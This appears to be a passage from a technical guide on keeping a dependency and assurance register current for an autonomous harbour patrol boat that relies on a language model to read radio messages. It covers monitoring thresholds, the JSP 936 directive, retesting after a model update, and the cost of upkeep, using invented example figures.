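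*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a driverless race car that lost data from its motion sensors for 400 milliseconds at the Yas Marina circuit in April 2024 and stopped safely. The team later replayed the fault in simulation to find out how long the car could have continued. The trigger for a safe stop was uncertainty in the car's estimated position above a limit of 0.03 square metres.

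The patrol boat's owner could monitor three assumptions in the same way, again with invented limits.

| Assumption | Sign | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship-traffic data is current | Age of the positions of nearby ships under way | 30 seconds | The boat slows down |
| The language model reads messages as well as it did when accepted | Results on the 200 recorded messages | A statistically significant fall | Route limits go to the operator |
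| An operator can respond in time | Delay between an alarm and a decision | 15 seconds | Each operator supervises fewer boats |

A ferry at 10 knots covers about 150 metres in 30 seconds, so the route planner must leave at least that much extra room for data just inside the limit. The limit should apply only to ships under way. Anchored ships normally broadcast their position about every three minutes, and if the boat slowed down for each of them, it would move slowly all day and someone would eventually turn the alarm off.

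When the language model's test results drop, the operator should start setting the route limits immediately, while the engineers repeat the test to rule out chance. This does little harm if the first result was a false alarm. The owner also needs to write down who may return the job to the model and what evidence they need first. Otherwise, a busy operator may switch it back on without that evidence.

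### What JSP 936 requires during use and after a change

The paragraphs on use and modification in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, make a good checklist for a harbour owner, although the directive is not binding on one. Paragraph 177 requires a clear definition of the operational design domain. Paragraphs 179 and 180 require monitoring but let the team decide how often. The boat's software should check the age of traffic data every few seconds, while a weekly test may be enough for the language model.

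Paragraph 180 also recommends that an expert check the output when AI supports important or risky decisions, which fits the operator's check on radio messages. Under paragraph 178, teams should consider the risks of using and managing AI in their operating procedures.

Paragraphs 172 and 176 require retesting after an update to the AI or a substantive change to its host system. Paragraph 175 requires engineers to consider differences between the test environment and the final system. For example, if they test the boat's vision model on an office computer, they have to consider how the computer on board differs. When a team intends to modify the AI, paragraph 181 requires processes that give continued assurance that it behaves acceptably. It recommends, but does not require, that these processes include steps to understand and manage changes in risk.

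The ministry also commits to reviewing the directive at least every two years, and version 1.1 dates from November 2024. An entry that cites one of these paragraphs should therefore include the version number.

### Events that reopen an entry

A six-monthly review can leave an entry wrong for months, so some events should reopen it at once:

- A new version of the service, or of the boat's software that uses it.
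- A new supplier, including a change further down the supply chain.
- A new area of use, such as a second harbour with stronger tides or different radio phrases.
- The approaching end of a contract. If replacing the language model takes 98 days, the owner needs to start at least that long before the end date.
- An incident elsewhere. After reading about the *Rosco Poplar*, for example, the owner should check how many of the boat's instruments rely on one receiver.

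Incidents elsewhere are the easiest to miss because nobody notifies the owner. One person should have the job of reading accident reports and suppliers' incident pages.

### Tracing one model update

Suppose the provider replaces the version of the language model that the owner accepted on 5 October 2026. The engineers search the record for everything that relies on the old version and decide what they can keep.

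| Evidence (invented example) | Still valid? | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| 196 of 200 test messages correct, including all 50 closures | No | Run all 200 on the new version |
| The boat's software handles refusals and badly formatted replies | No | Repeat the test, with empty and cut-off replies as well |
| 20 operator drills | Partly | Keep the time the boat needs to leave a basin, but repeat the drills with the new model's mistakes |
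| Number of messages that both language models misread | No | Compare the new version with the second model |
| The port gives five minutes' notice of closures | Yes | Nothing |
| The boat's hold-over time without a satellite signal | Yes | Nothing |

They then trace each invalid result to the claims that rely on it. The test messages support the claim that the model misses fewer than about 6% of closures. Together with the drills, they also support the control for hazard 7, a boat in a basin with divers. The operator should set the route limits until the engineers repeat this work.

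A new version can be more accurate overall and still weaken the argument. Suppose it gets 198 messages right but misses one of the 50 closures. Its accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, but the highest miss rate consistent with the closure results, at the same 95% confidence level, also rises, from about 6% to 9%. Even if the operators repeat their 20 successful drills, the upper limit on closures missed by both the model and the operator rises from about one in 120 to one in 80. The owner may have good reason to keep the old version while the provider still offers it.

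### How to recognise a stale or hollow map

A dependency map can be stale, meaning it was once accurate, or hollow, meaning it never had much evidence behind it. A reviewer can find many stale entries by checking dates. For example, the latest test may be older than the latest software update, or the named owner may have left the company. The reviewer can also compare the register with a recent week of network records and look for services that appear in only one of them.

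Dependency maps that have not been properly checked or tested often look tidy. Warning signs include a review of every entry on the same afternoon with no changes, fallbacks with no exercise date, and logged alarms with no recorded response. A long run of perfect drills is also a reason to check whether the exercises are too easy.

A reviewer with only an hour could pick one supplier notice from the past year and look for the resulting change in the register, then ask the operator on duty to carry out one fallback in a simulator without time to prepare. These checks don't cover the whole record, but they are hard to pass with paperwork alone.

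### Whether the upkeep is worth its cost

Suppose the patrol boat's register has 12 entries, four of them critical. Each year the owner holds four half-day exercises for four people, which takes 64 hours of staff time. Reviewing every entry twice a year, at an hour per review, takes another 24 hours. If six events each reopen an entry and take a day to resolve, that adds 48 hours. The total is 136 hours a year, or about three and a half working weeks for one person.

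A prepared exit plan would save 1,632 hours of radio listening if the language model's supplier withdrew without notice. That is as much time as 12 years of upkeep takes, but this may never happen, so the staff time saved may not justify the upkeep. The case for upkeep is much stronger for failures that could injure someone, such as a missed closure while divers are in the water.

Reviewing the eight non-critical entries only when an event reopens them saves the owner just 16 hours. The exercises take the most time, so a manager looking to save time may cut them first, but they provide the only direct evidence that people can still do the work. An owner who does not have time to exercise a fallback should mark it as untested and rank the dependency as if it had no fallback.
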